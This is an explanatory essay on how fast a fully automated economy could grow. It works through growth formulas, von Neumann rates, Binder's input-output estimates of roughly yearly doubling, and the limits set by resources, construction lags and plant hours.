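# How fast an economy could grow if AI systems reproduce their own capital

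## What self-reproducing capital is and how growth rates compound

Self-reproducing capital means machines, factories and computers that can together make more of themselves without human labour. No country has this today, because people still build, run and repair every steel mill, chip plant and power station, and factories can't produce the workers they need. If AI systems and robots did all of that work, an economy could produce its own workforce along with its equipment. Forecasts by economists and AI researchers of how fast it would then grow range from a few percent a year, roughly the present pace of rich countries, to output doubling every year, or eventually every few weeks. Most of the high estimates assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every task needed to produce goods, including making machines.

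Capital is the stock of durable things that people use to produce other things, such as lathes, trucks, warehouses, power lines and servers. Investment is the part of a year's output that goes into that stock. Depreciation is the share of the stock that wears out or goes out of date in a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses American depreciation rates of 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures.

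Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Steel that a carmaker buys does not count separately, because the price of the car already includes it. GDP is only one measure of output, and the choice of measure matters a good deal once machines produce mainly for other machines. The savings rate is the share of output that an economy reinvests instead of consuming. Binder's shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), puts American consumption at about four-fifths of output, which leaves a savings rate of about 0.2.

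### Why extra machines run short of workers

Ten machinists with ten lathes gain a little from an eleventh lathe and almost nothing from a twentieth. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it applies to whole economies too. A common approximation makes output proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour, and the one-third is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays fixed, output rises by 26 percent. Adding the same number of machines again raises output by 18 percent of its original level, and the next batch adds 15 percent. But every batch needs replacing at the same rate as it wears out. Eventually, replacing worn-out machines takes all the investment, and the stock stops growing.

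Rich economies have kept growing because technology increases what each hour of work produces. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put this improvement at around 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Capital accumulates as output grows, but labour does not, so scarce labour limits output. Inventions that make labour more productive therefore tend to be the most profitable to develop.

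In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), Korinek writes that land, rather than labour, was the scarce input before industrialisation. Population could grow, but the available land limited how many people it could feed. Industry then made machines plentiful and labour scarce. Wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold.

If the economy can build workers too, doubling machines and workers together doubles output, because the one-third and two-thirds powers add up to one. Each further doubling does the same. Binder uses factories as an example. Building more of them today achieves little because nobody is available to staff them, but an automated economy could manufacture the staff too. Land and minerals would still be in limited supply and could bring back diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek expect no hard limit from natural resources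 in the foreseeable future, partly because these now account for less than 5 percent of income, though they allow that scarcity could slow growth somewhat.

### A formula for growth with one good

The simplest model has a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital. Write Y for output per year and K for the capital stock. The capital-output ratio v is K divided by Y, the value of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. Each year the economy adds investment of sY to its stock, where s is the savings rate, and loses dK to depreciation, where d is the depreciation rate. The stock therefore changes by sY − dK. Dividing by K, and remembering that Y/K is 1/v, gives the growth rate:

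g = s/v − d

As long as v is constant, output grows at the same rate as capital. Trammell and Korinek use an equivalent equation with A in place of 1/v and interpret A as the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

If v = 3 and d = 5 percent, an economy with a savings rate of 0.2 grows at 0.067 − 0.05, or about 1.7 percent a year. If it reinvests everything, so that s = 1, it grows at 0.333 − 0.05, or about 28 percent. Growth rises seventeenfold when saving rises fivefold because replacing worn-out capital takes 15 percent of output (v times d) whatever the savings rate. That leaves 5 percent of output for expansion when the economy invests 20 percent, and 85 percent when it invests everything.

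The 1.7 percent happens to resemble present-day growth but does not explain it. With a fixed workforce and no new technology, v would rise gradually from 3 as the number of machines grew faster than the number of people available to use them. Growth would stop at v = 4, where investing 20 percent of output exactly covers 5 percent wear on the stock. Automation keeps v from rising. It also gives owners a reason to save far more, since new capital no longer lacks workers.

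Two estimates imply that v is below 3. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, value the American capital stock at $70 trillion. Dividing that by the 2024 GDP of $29 trillion that Trammell and Korinek cite gives a v of about 2.4, which raises the growth rate under full reinvestment to about 36 percent. Binder's estimate of the growth rate, based on detailed official tables of what each industry buys from the others, is higher still. In the one-good formula, it would correspond to a v of about 1.5 if depreciation stays at 5 percent. Part of the difference arises because Binder models an economy that has shifted heavily towards machinery, metals and construction, whereas the national average includes everything people own and use.

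### Converting between growth rates

Writers on this subject use annual rates, continuous rates and doubling times, and sometimes mix them. An annual rate r is the fractional increase in output from one year to the next. A continuous rate g is the growth rate per year when growth compounds constantly, so that new capital starts contributing at once. The two satisfy 1 + r = e^g, where e is about 2.718. The doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by g.

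The difference between a continuous rate and annual growth matters much only when growth is fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a basic estimate of 0.61 per year as a continuous rate, assuming that labour is free and plants run their current hours. This is equivalent to annual growth of about 84 percent. The 28 percent in the example above assumes that the economy installs its new machines once a year; with continuous compounding, the same figures give about 33 percent.

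| Annual growth | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 0.046 | 15 years | 2 |
| 7% | 0.068 | 10 years | 2.8 |
| 16.6% | 0.154 | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 84% | 0.61 | 1.1 years | about 9,400 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | about 32,800 |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest starting with the last column, by asking how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, and only then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another fifteen years at that pace makes the country a hundred times as rich. Moll and Imas add that growth will not jump overnight, so faster growth later has to make up for a slow start.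 If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output by year fifteen requires about 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten.

The threshold for "explosive growth" is usually set at 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent, so recovery from a disaster doesn't count. That is roughly ten times today's growth rate, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls such a pace unprecedented even for poor countries that are catching up quickly with rich ones. GDP per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

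### Constant growth, accelerating growth and one-off gains

The claim that AI will make the economy grow much faster can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

One case is high constant growth. The one-good formula describes this case, since s, v and d do not change and so g does not either. An economy that doubles every year has a constant growth rate, though it can look as if it is accelerating because it adds more each year than in all previous years combined. New technology plays no part in this growth. Binder's estimate is of this kind by design, because it holds production methods at their 2017 state apart from the automation of labour.

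A stronger claim is that the growth rate itself keeps rising. This can happen if technology keeps improving the machines, so that each one builds more machines per year than the last generation did and v in the formula keeps falling. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. One robot becomes two, then six, and a fourfold increase in the third year would make twenty-four. The doubling time shrinks as growth speeds up. Whether it would keep shrinking depends on how hard it is to find new ideas and on whether machines can do research as well as production, and growth models differ on both points.

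The most modest claim is that AI will raise the level of output once. A new technology spreads, the economy becomes permanently richer than it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it but stopped doing so once the market was saturated. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, describes the Industrial Revolution, electrification and computers similarly, as large gains in living standards after which growth settled down. The Industrial Revolution is a doubtful example, because Trammell and Korinek count it as a lasting acceleration of growth.

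A one-off gain can be large, which makes it easy to mistake for a permanent rise in the growth rate. Suppose AI raised output tenfold over fifteen years and then raised it no further. Growth would average 16.6 percent a year over that period, and an observer in year eight could not tell from GDP figures alone whether growth had become permanently faster. Erdil and Besiroglu list a rapid burst of automation as one of their three routes to explosive growth, and they accept that the surge might be temporary.

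### How far the estimates spread

At the low end, Acemoglu (2024) estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that AI will add a total of 0.93 to 1.16 percent to American GDP over ten years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. American growth has averaged 3 percent since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so it would stay at a few percent. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years and anything above 10 percent extremely unlikely. Erdil and Besiroglu find growth of 30 percent or more plausible, and give about even odds that widespread automation will occur and be followed by such growth before the end of the century. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar project the fastest growth, with doubling times that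 eventually fall to days or weeks as technology improves.

Some of these people are forecasting different things. Acemoglu looks ten years ahead and starts from studies of what AI could do around 2023. Those studies imply that AI could affect about 20 percent of American labour tasks and that firms could profitably hand just under a quarter of those to AI. Acemoglu also leaves out any transformation of science, considering it unlikely within the decade. Binder assumes full automation without predicting when it will come, and treats both 2030 and 2050 as possible. Moll and Imas agree that standard theory permits double-digit growth but object to the timetable. Forecasts of 4 to 5 percent growth until 2041 and of yearly doubling at some later date could therefore both be right.

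In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder goes further and argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". This seems to overlook economic reasons for expecting slow growth. Moll and Imas doubt that automation will spread quickly across the whole economy, but they also have two economic doubts that better robots would not settle. They doubt that people will keep spending heavily on whatever machines come to produce, and that firms will find enough buyers to justify the investment.

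## The case that an automated economy could double about once a year

Binder calculates how fast factories, machines and power stations could copy themselves if they needed no human workers and all their output went into expansion. This is a physical limit, and it leaves aside whether people would want the extra machines or pay for them. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand with given production methods if it reinvests everything. Binder works it out for several hundred industries, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with two goods.

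### Steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. One installed machine produces one unit of steel a year. Producing one new machine a year takes one unit of steel and half the capacity of an installed machine. The machines run without operators, and 10 percent of them wear out each year.

Out of 300 machines, let 200 make steel. They produce 200 units a year, and the other 100 machines can turn that steel into 200 new machines. Thirty of these replace machines that have worn out, so the stock grows by 170. Put generally, each new machine per year occupies one machine to make its steel and half a machine to build it, or 1.5 in all. The growth rate is therefore

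g = 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57 per year

As a continuous rate, this means a doubling in 1.2 years.

Any other division of the machines gives slower growth. With 150 machines in each industry, there is only enough steel for 150 new machines, so half the machine shops stand idle and growth drops to 0.40. With 240 making steel and 60 building machines, steel piles up unused and growth drops to 0.30.

No division of machines between steel mills and machine shops can make the stock grow faster than 57 percent a year, because a machine earns that return in either place. If a machine costs $1 and a unit of steel costs 67 cents, a machine in a steel mill earns 67 cents a year and loses 10 cents to wear, which leaves 57 cents. A machine shop with half a machine sells one $1 machine a year, pays 67 cents for steel and loses 5 cents to wear. That leaves 28 cents on 50 cents of capital, which is also about 57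 percent. The growth rate of the stock therefore equals the rate of return.

The economy also has to build the robots and computers that replace its workers. Suppose they raise the requirement from 1.5 machines to 1.65. Growth falls to 1/1.65 − 0.1 = 0.51 a year, and the doubling time rises to 1.4 years. Replacing every worker lowers the growth rate by about a tenth, because the robots and computers add only a tenth to the capital the economy has to copy.

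### Von Neumann's theorem and Leontief's tables

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, proved that a steady growth rate of this kind exists for any number of goods and production processes. It is the highest rate that the technology allows, and it equals the rate of interest. He assumed constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. He also assumed that labour could expand without limit and that people reinvested all income beyond the necessities of life.

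Few economists thought this described a real economy, and Zalai (2004) writes in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* that von Neumann was careful not to present it as one. Zalai also quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who admired the method but called the work "a paper that is not very good economics". The assumption about labour was false for humans, who take about twenty years to raise and train. It would be roughly true of an economy that manufactured its own workers, which is why Binder can apply the theorem in practice.

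The data come from separate work on input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief began compiling them at Harvard in 1932. The first tables divided the American economy of 1919 and 1929 into 44 sectors, according to *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli 2001). Leontief assumed that an industry's inputs rise in fixed proportion to its output, because he wanted a rule whose numbers he could get from existing statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics hired him in 1941, and its staff then moved equipment purchases out of the main table because, as Kohli explains, a bakery needs more flour to make more bread but not necessarily more ovens.

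Using the tables, the Bureau concluded that even America's enlarged wartime steel capacity might prove too small, though many people in 1945 expected peace to leave the mills idle. According to Binder, Leontief's projection of steel requirements for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that fixed recipes work over five years of ordinary change. Binder applies them to a larger change, since an economy built for maximum growth would have a very different mix of industries.

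At least one group had combined the theorem with the tables before. In *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) used American tables for four years between 1919 and 1947, condensed to nine industries. Output multiplied by 1.92 per period with the 1919 methods and by 2.39 with those of 1939. They called such rates unreasonably high and attributed them to the tables, which covered purchases of materials but not the stock of machines and buildings or the supply of labour. Binder adds data on equipment and structures, and replaces workers with robots and computing.

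### The calculation with 398 industries

Binder uses tables for 2017 from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the American agency that compiles GDP. They are the most recent at full detail. From these and related statistics Binder builds three matrices, each with a row for every good and a column for every industry:

- A, for current inputs, gives the dollars of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
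- B, for capital, gives the dollars of each good that the industry must hold as equipment and structures per dollar of yearly output.
- D, for depreciation, gives the dollars of each good that it must buy every year to replace what wears out.

Write x for the list of all industries' yearly outputs and c for consumption. Everything the economy makes must go somewhere, so

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

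The third term is the new capital that industries install in order to grow. Binder ignores foreign trade and sets consumption to zero to find the maximum. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt equals gx, and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after industries have used materials and replaced worn-out capital. The right side is what they need in order to expand at rate g. Kogelschatz, in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*, gives the same condition for Leontief's own growth model, without a separate term for wear.

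For most values of g, the equation has no solution in which all outputs are zero or more. To find the value that works, multiply both sides by the inverse of (I − A − D):

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

The matrix on the left counts all the output needed, directly and through suppliers, to equip each industry. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that such a matrix has a largest eigenvalue, which is the number by which it multiplies some list of non-negative outputs without changing their proportions. That eigenvalue is 1/g. For steel and machines it is 1.76, the number of years that 300 machines adding 170 a year would take to copy themselves if the copies stood idle. The copies actually start work at once, so the economy doubles in 1.2 years. The argument from prices also applies here, so no other mix of industries can sustain faster growth.

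Szyld (1985) showed in *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution* that balanced growth is possible if every sector depends on all the others for materials or capital. Real economies don't quite meet this condition. No steel mill needs toys, for example. Consumer goods of this kind drop out of Binder's solution. A worse problem is that the method could pick out a tiny, self-sufficient part of the economy that happens to multiply quickly. Hamburger and colleagues call the result a "rabbit rate", after an imaginary sector that produces only rabbits.

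Binder's mix of industries is broad. Construction rises from 4.7 percent of output today to 19.5 percent, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. Binder warns against reading these shares literally, since relative prices would change as the economy shifted.

The government publishes capital stocks for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 narrower industries the capital intensity of its group. The capital is divided into roughly 60 types of asset. Binder also adds public roads, water systems and power companies, which private firms depend on but do not own, raising the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

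### How many hours the plants run

A machine that runs twice as long makes about twice as much steel, so the economy needs fewer machines for the same output. In the two-good example, doubling all operating hours would cut the requirement from 1.5 machines to 0.75 and raise growth from 0.57 to 1.23, while the materials in each product would stay the same. Plant hours are therefore one of the strongest influences on the result, and Binder computes every estimate for four cases.

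In the first case, plants run as surveys show they do now. In the second, "full production", no machine is idle during the hours a plant is already staffed. In the third, "emergency" use, plants run day and night, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance and cooling. In the fourth, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week without stopping, which Binder treats as a theoretical ceiling. A robot economy would probably fall between the third and fourth cases.

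| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full production | Emergency use | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The manufacturing figures are based on a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce. The survey does not cover mining, utilities or construction, so Binder uses other statistics for them, including a 40-hour working week in construction. The last column therefore assumes that construction equipment can run for more than four times its present hours, which is a much larger departure from observed practice than emergency use.

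Harder use might also wear machines out faster, but the official depreciation rates depend on age alone. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and 9 points lower with plants running around the clock, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. However, the official rates are somewhat too high for an economy with fixed technology, because they include obsolescence, which would not occur there.

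### Robots and computing

Binder counts labour as free in the first row of the table. In the second, he adds the cost of the equipment that would replace each industry's workers, in proportion to what the industry now spends on labour. That equipment is computing for office jobs, and computing plus a robot body for physical jobs.

Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 at mass production, since a robot contains much the same kinds of parts as a car, and notes that Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000. A robot working around the clock works 8,760 hours a year, replacing about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in roughly six weeks.

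The computing estimate starts from a server with eight AI chips, which costs $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. How many people it could replace depends on how much computation it takes to do what a human brain does, which nobody knows. Binder uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion operations a second would plausibly be enough. The server performs about 30 times as many and can run around the clock, while people work only 2,000 hours a year, so one server could replace about 130 of them. Binder says it would pay for itself in about a week. At the $70,000 a year that Binder allows per worker, it would take closer to two and a half weeks, but this error doesn't affect the growth model, which uses the underlying costs.

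Together, robots and computing lower growth from 0.85 to 0.79 at emergency use. If both cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46, and the economy doubles every 1.5 years. At current plant hours, the same increase lowers growth from 0.56 to 0.33, and doubling takes 2.1 years. Binder claims in a later essay that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with the fall of about 40 percent in both cases.

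AI that could do all human work might at first need far more computing hardware than the factor of ten in Binder's pessimistic case allows, since Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. Binder expects any such problem to be temporary, because the cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly.

### Ore, oil and gas

Fast growth would use up the best deposits first. If an ore contains half as much metal, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock to get each ton of metal, so Binder assumes that the capital needed per ton is inversely proportional to the ore's grade.

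Copper poses the most serious problem among the metals that industry uses in bulk. Miners in 1900 worked ore with about 2 percent copper, and today's ore has about 0.5 percent. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. Binder estimates that producing a ton of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital as today in an economy twice as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. At roughly 0.1 percent copper, the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Power lines and motors could use aluminium instead, though they would be bulkier. Iron, the main material of a fast-growing economy, is so plentiful that its cost barely changes.

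Mineral depletion has little effect on the growth rate, because metal mining uses a small part of the economy's capital. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much capital, growth at emergency use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 per year. Binder estimates that depletion of all minerals would realistically lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year.

Oil, however, could limit this growth. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Building a second capital stock as large as the present one would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than is left, and an economy growing at 0.59 per year would reach that size in less than three years. Gas would last longer, and coal longer still, though burning that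 much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

In the table, Binder represents both worse ores and the move away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining and drilling require, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. That reduction looks too small, because Binder's separate model of an all-electric economy gives only 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, at the costs projected for 2030. Construction lags would lower those figures to around 0.4, or a doubling in about 1.7 years. The headline rate of 0.59 therefore seems to fit the first two or three doublings, while oil lasts, better than it fits a steady state with today's methods.

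### Waiting for new plants to open

Materials that go into a half-built factory produce nothing until it opens, and meanwhile the rest of the economy keeps growing. In the two-good example, suppose a new machine takes τ years to enter service. By then the working stock is e^(gτ) times as large as when the machine left the workshop. For each machine that was working at that earlier date, the economy now needs (g + 0.1)e^(gτ) new ones to keep growing and to replace worn-out stock. It built 1/1.5 of them, so

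(g + 0.1)e^(gτ) = 1/1.5

With no delay, this gives 0.57 as before. A six-month delay lowers it to 0.44 and raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.6. Delays alone can never stop growth, but they reduce the rate by a larger fraction when growth is faster, by about a fifth in the last column of the table and about an eighth in the first.

Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders use materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a one-year build. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive. Binder's figures therefore assume that builders usually match the faster end of current practice.

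Longer delays would slow growth less than one might expect. If the average wait were six months for equipment and two years for structures, the growth rate at emergency use would still be 0.46 before accounting for mining and energy. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a separate lag for each sector instead of the two averages and gets 0.68, compared with 0.63 using the averages.

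With every correction included, the economy doubles in about a year and a half at today's plant hours, in 1.2 years at emergency levels of plant use, and in about nine months if plants never stop. These figures assume that nobody consumes anything and apply only once industry has shifted to the fastest-growing mix.

### Other countries and earlier estimates

Self-reproduction might look easier in American statistics than in those of other countries, so Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using data with only 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, growth at current plant use ranges from 0.39 per year in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year), with an average of 0.54. The United States is at the average, compared with 0.61 in the detailed American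 tables.

It is reassuring that no country's estimate is anywhere near as low as present-day growth, but the ranking is less so. It's not obvious why Germany, with its large machinery industry, should be the slowest of the sixteen at copying its own machines. Differences in how statisticians value old capital may explain some of the spread. The comparison also omits China, the largest manufacturer. Binder says the appendices, which contain this comparison and the resource estimates, relied heavily on AI assistance and are less polished than the main text.

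Binder cites several earlier estimates as consistent with a doubling time of about a year. In the oldest, from 2001, the economist Robin Hanson added machine intelligence to a simple growth model and found that growth could rise by an order of magnitude or more. Hanson treated capital as a few broad aggregates, so his result does not depend on Binder's tables. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar looked at how quickly robots could build more robots. Assuming abundant AI labour and present physical technology, they tentatively put the doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", though they call the paper a rough research note. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically, which supports the prediction of much faster growth more than the specific doubling time. Binder also mentions the researcher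 Carl Shulman as an example of people who expect much more radical change than most economists do.

The agreement is some evidence for the estimates, since these writers used different methods. But all the estimates on Binder's list assume full automation, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption. The writers also belong to a small circle, and Davidson commented on a draft of Binder's work. Most of the agreement probably arises because industrial equipment in rich countries produces output worth its own cost within a few years at most, which nobody disputes. Given that, any reasonable model will predict fast growth once labour stops being scarce.

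### Average recipes, dollar figures and full automation

Binder's matrices describe the average American plant of 2017. Building more such plants would give the same results only if their production methods work as well at a much larger scale, and machinery's share of output would have to rise sixteenfold. New plants might well do better than the average, which includes old and badly placed ones. Binder adds that firms designed these methods around human workers and would find faster ones for robots. But an average for a whole group of industries can hide a product whose output is hard to expand, such as the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, which come from a handful of specialised suppliers.

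Binder's method of valuing capital could also overstate the growth rate. The official figures are net of depreciation, so a lathe that has lost half its value to age counts as half a lathe. If it still cuts nearly as much metal as a new one, copying the plant would take more new equipment than those figures show. Newer machines would need replacing less often, which would offset part of the difference.

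Changing the units of a good does not change the growth rate in a von Neumann model, so using dollar figures is less of a problem than it may seem. Hamburger and colleagues argued that such a model should use physical units such as tons. But if steel doubled in price, each car would contain twice as many dollars' worth of steel, and a dollar's worth of steel would need half as much equipment to make, so the two changes would cancel out. In the two-good example, the machines multiply at 0.57 whether steel costs 67 cents or $10.

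This fails when one row of the table combines different goods, or when buyers pay different prices for the same good. Hamburger and colleagues warned that merging industries can raise or lower the growth rate in ways that are hard to predict. Binder attributes the gap between the two American estimates, 0.54 and 0.61, to merging, but the estimates also use different capital data, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from merging. An error of that size would not matter much, because when an economy reinvests everything, raising its capital requirement by 10 percent lowers growth by about 10 percent. Kogelschatz found that this sensitivity depends heavily on consumption. In the two-good example, at a savings rate of 0.2, the same 10 percent increase would lower growth by more than a third.

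Binder assumes full automation, which is the least supported part of the case and cannot be tested with the tables. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Machines would not have to replace doctors or babysitters, because the growth rate depends mainly on manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. They would still have to repair furnaces, wire substations and clear jammed conveyor belts, and the $30,000 robot that would do this work is not yet on sale.

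If a few tasks could not yet be automated, people who had lost other jobs could do them. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, this would take about five years, and Binder expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. The calculation assumes that almost anyone can do the remaining work. If that work required experienced electricians or chip engineers, the shortage would begin much sooner.

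## The case for doubling in months or weeks

Binder's estimate of one doubling a year is for an economy that copies the average American plant of 2017, including its offices and car parks. Growth could be faster if firms chose methods that suit robots. Binder estimates that methods in use now, or at some time since 1947, would allow a doubling every four to eight months. Doubling in weeks depends on technology that nobody has built at scale, such as solar panels that last one year and take very little energy to make.

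### Methods that already exist

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year. It assumes that plants run at emergency hours, that the economy pays for its robots and computers, and that builders match the fastest construction times on record and lose no time to permits.

Much of what a firm buys today it needs only because it employs people. A mining company buys lunches, rents offices for its managers and runs a payroll department, and its trucks have cabs. A mine run by robots needs none of this. Leaving such things out raises the growth rate to 0.88, and the biggest savings come from office and commercial buildings. Binder is more confident of this change than of the others, though the share of accounting and consulting that exists to manage human staff is a crude guess.

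AI could also run every plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the gap to things AI could supply, such as good management and research. The improvement is modest, partly because Binder assumes half of it saves only labour, which is already cheap.

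Equipment could be lighter and wear out sooner. At today's interest rate of about 5 percent, it makes sense to pay extra for a machine that lasts thirty years. An economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold over those thirty years, so the machine's later years would hardly matter. On optimistic assumptions, cheaper and shorter-lived equipment would by itself add a little under 0.17 to the starting rate of 0.68. Those assumptions are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

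Finally, firms could use more labour and less machinery, because robots would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the present wage. The size of the switch depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. Economists have estimated it from small changes in wages, so Binder has to extrapolate their results to a fall of more than 90 percent. Together with better-run plants and shorter-lived equipment, this switch raises growth from 0.88 to 1.28, or to 1.41 under the most optimistic assumptions about equipment.

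Old production methods give another way to estimate the gain from using more labour. If labour were free, the American economy could grow more than twice as fast with its 1947 methods as with recent ones, because firms have since replaced workers with machinery. In Binder's example, when labour costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers is a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment.

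Binder found 97 goods that are similar enough across the years to compare. For each one, a computer program picks the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. An old method must use most of the supply chain from its own year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter needs construction and legal services from 1972. Robots and computers always come from 2017.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
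|---|---|---|
| Average plants of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without costs that exist only for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also with better-run plants, short-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for goods measured in physical units, without human-only costs | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better-run plants and short-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | under 5 months |

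Binder's central range is 1 to 2 per year, and the lower end has much better support than the upper end. The figure of 1.12 comes from comparing tons with tons and kilowatt-hours with kilowatt-hours, while the highest figures come from comparing some goods by their inflation-adjusted sales and also rely on Claude's guesses about equipment. A 1947 steel mill predates modern pollution rules, and the calculation leaves out the cost of dirtier air.

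Fuel is a bigger difficulty. Binder has not recalculated the effect of resource depletion for these faster economies. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy is several times larger, and an economy growing at 1.28 per year would be five times as large after fifteen months. Growth would then depend on coal, gas or a better way of generating electricity.

### Why delays matter more at higher speed

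Construction lags also cost more as growth speeds up, because the economy outgrows each new plant by more before it opens. Suppose that nothing wears out and that each machine can build a machines a year, which enter service after a delay of τ years. The earlier formula for the growth rate g then becomes

g × e^(gτ) = a

With a delay of six months, growth falls further and further behind what the machines could achieve without it:

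| Machines built per machine per year (a) | Growth rate with a six-month delay | Growth lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 43% |
| 4 | 1.71 | 57% |

Each doubling of machine productivity helps less than the one before. Once the economy doubles in about the time it takes to open a plant, builders gain more by finishing plants sooner than by making machines more productive. But some steps are hard to speed up. Concrete needs time to harden, and the lining of a new furnace cracks if it heats up too quickly.

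### Robots that get cheaper as they multiply

The assumption that technology stands still would soon fail. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and their inventions to transform production further. *The Industrial Explosion* is an attempt to work out how fast the economy could then grow.

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them in real time. They estimate that this would bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better organisation would triple what firms produce, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. The tenfold estimate is probably too high even if each factor is right, because doubling both the workforce and its productivity would quadruple effective labour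 without adding machines. With the usual exponents of one-third for capital and two-thirds for labour, four times as much labour would raise output only about 2.5 times, and the total gain would be nearer sevenfold.

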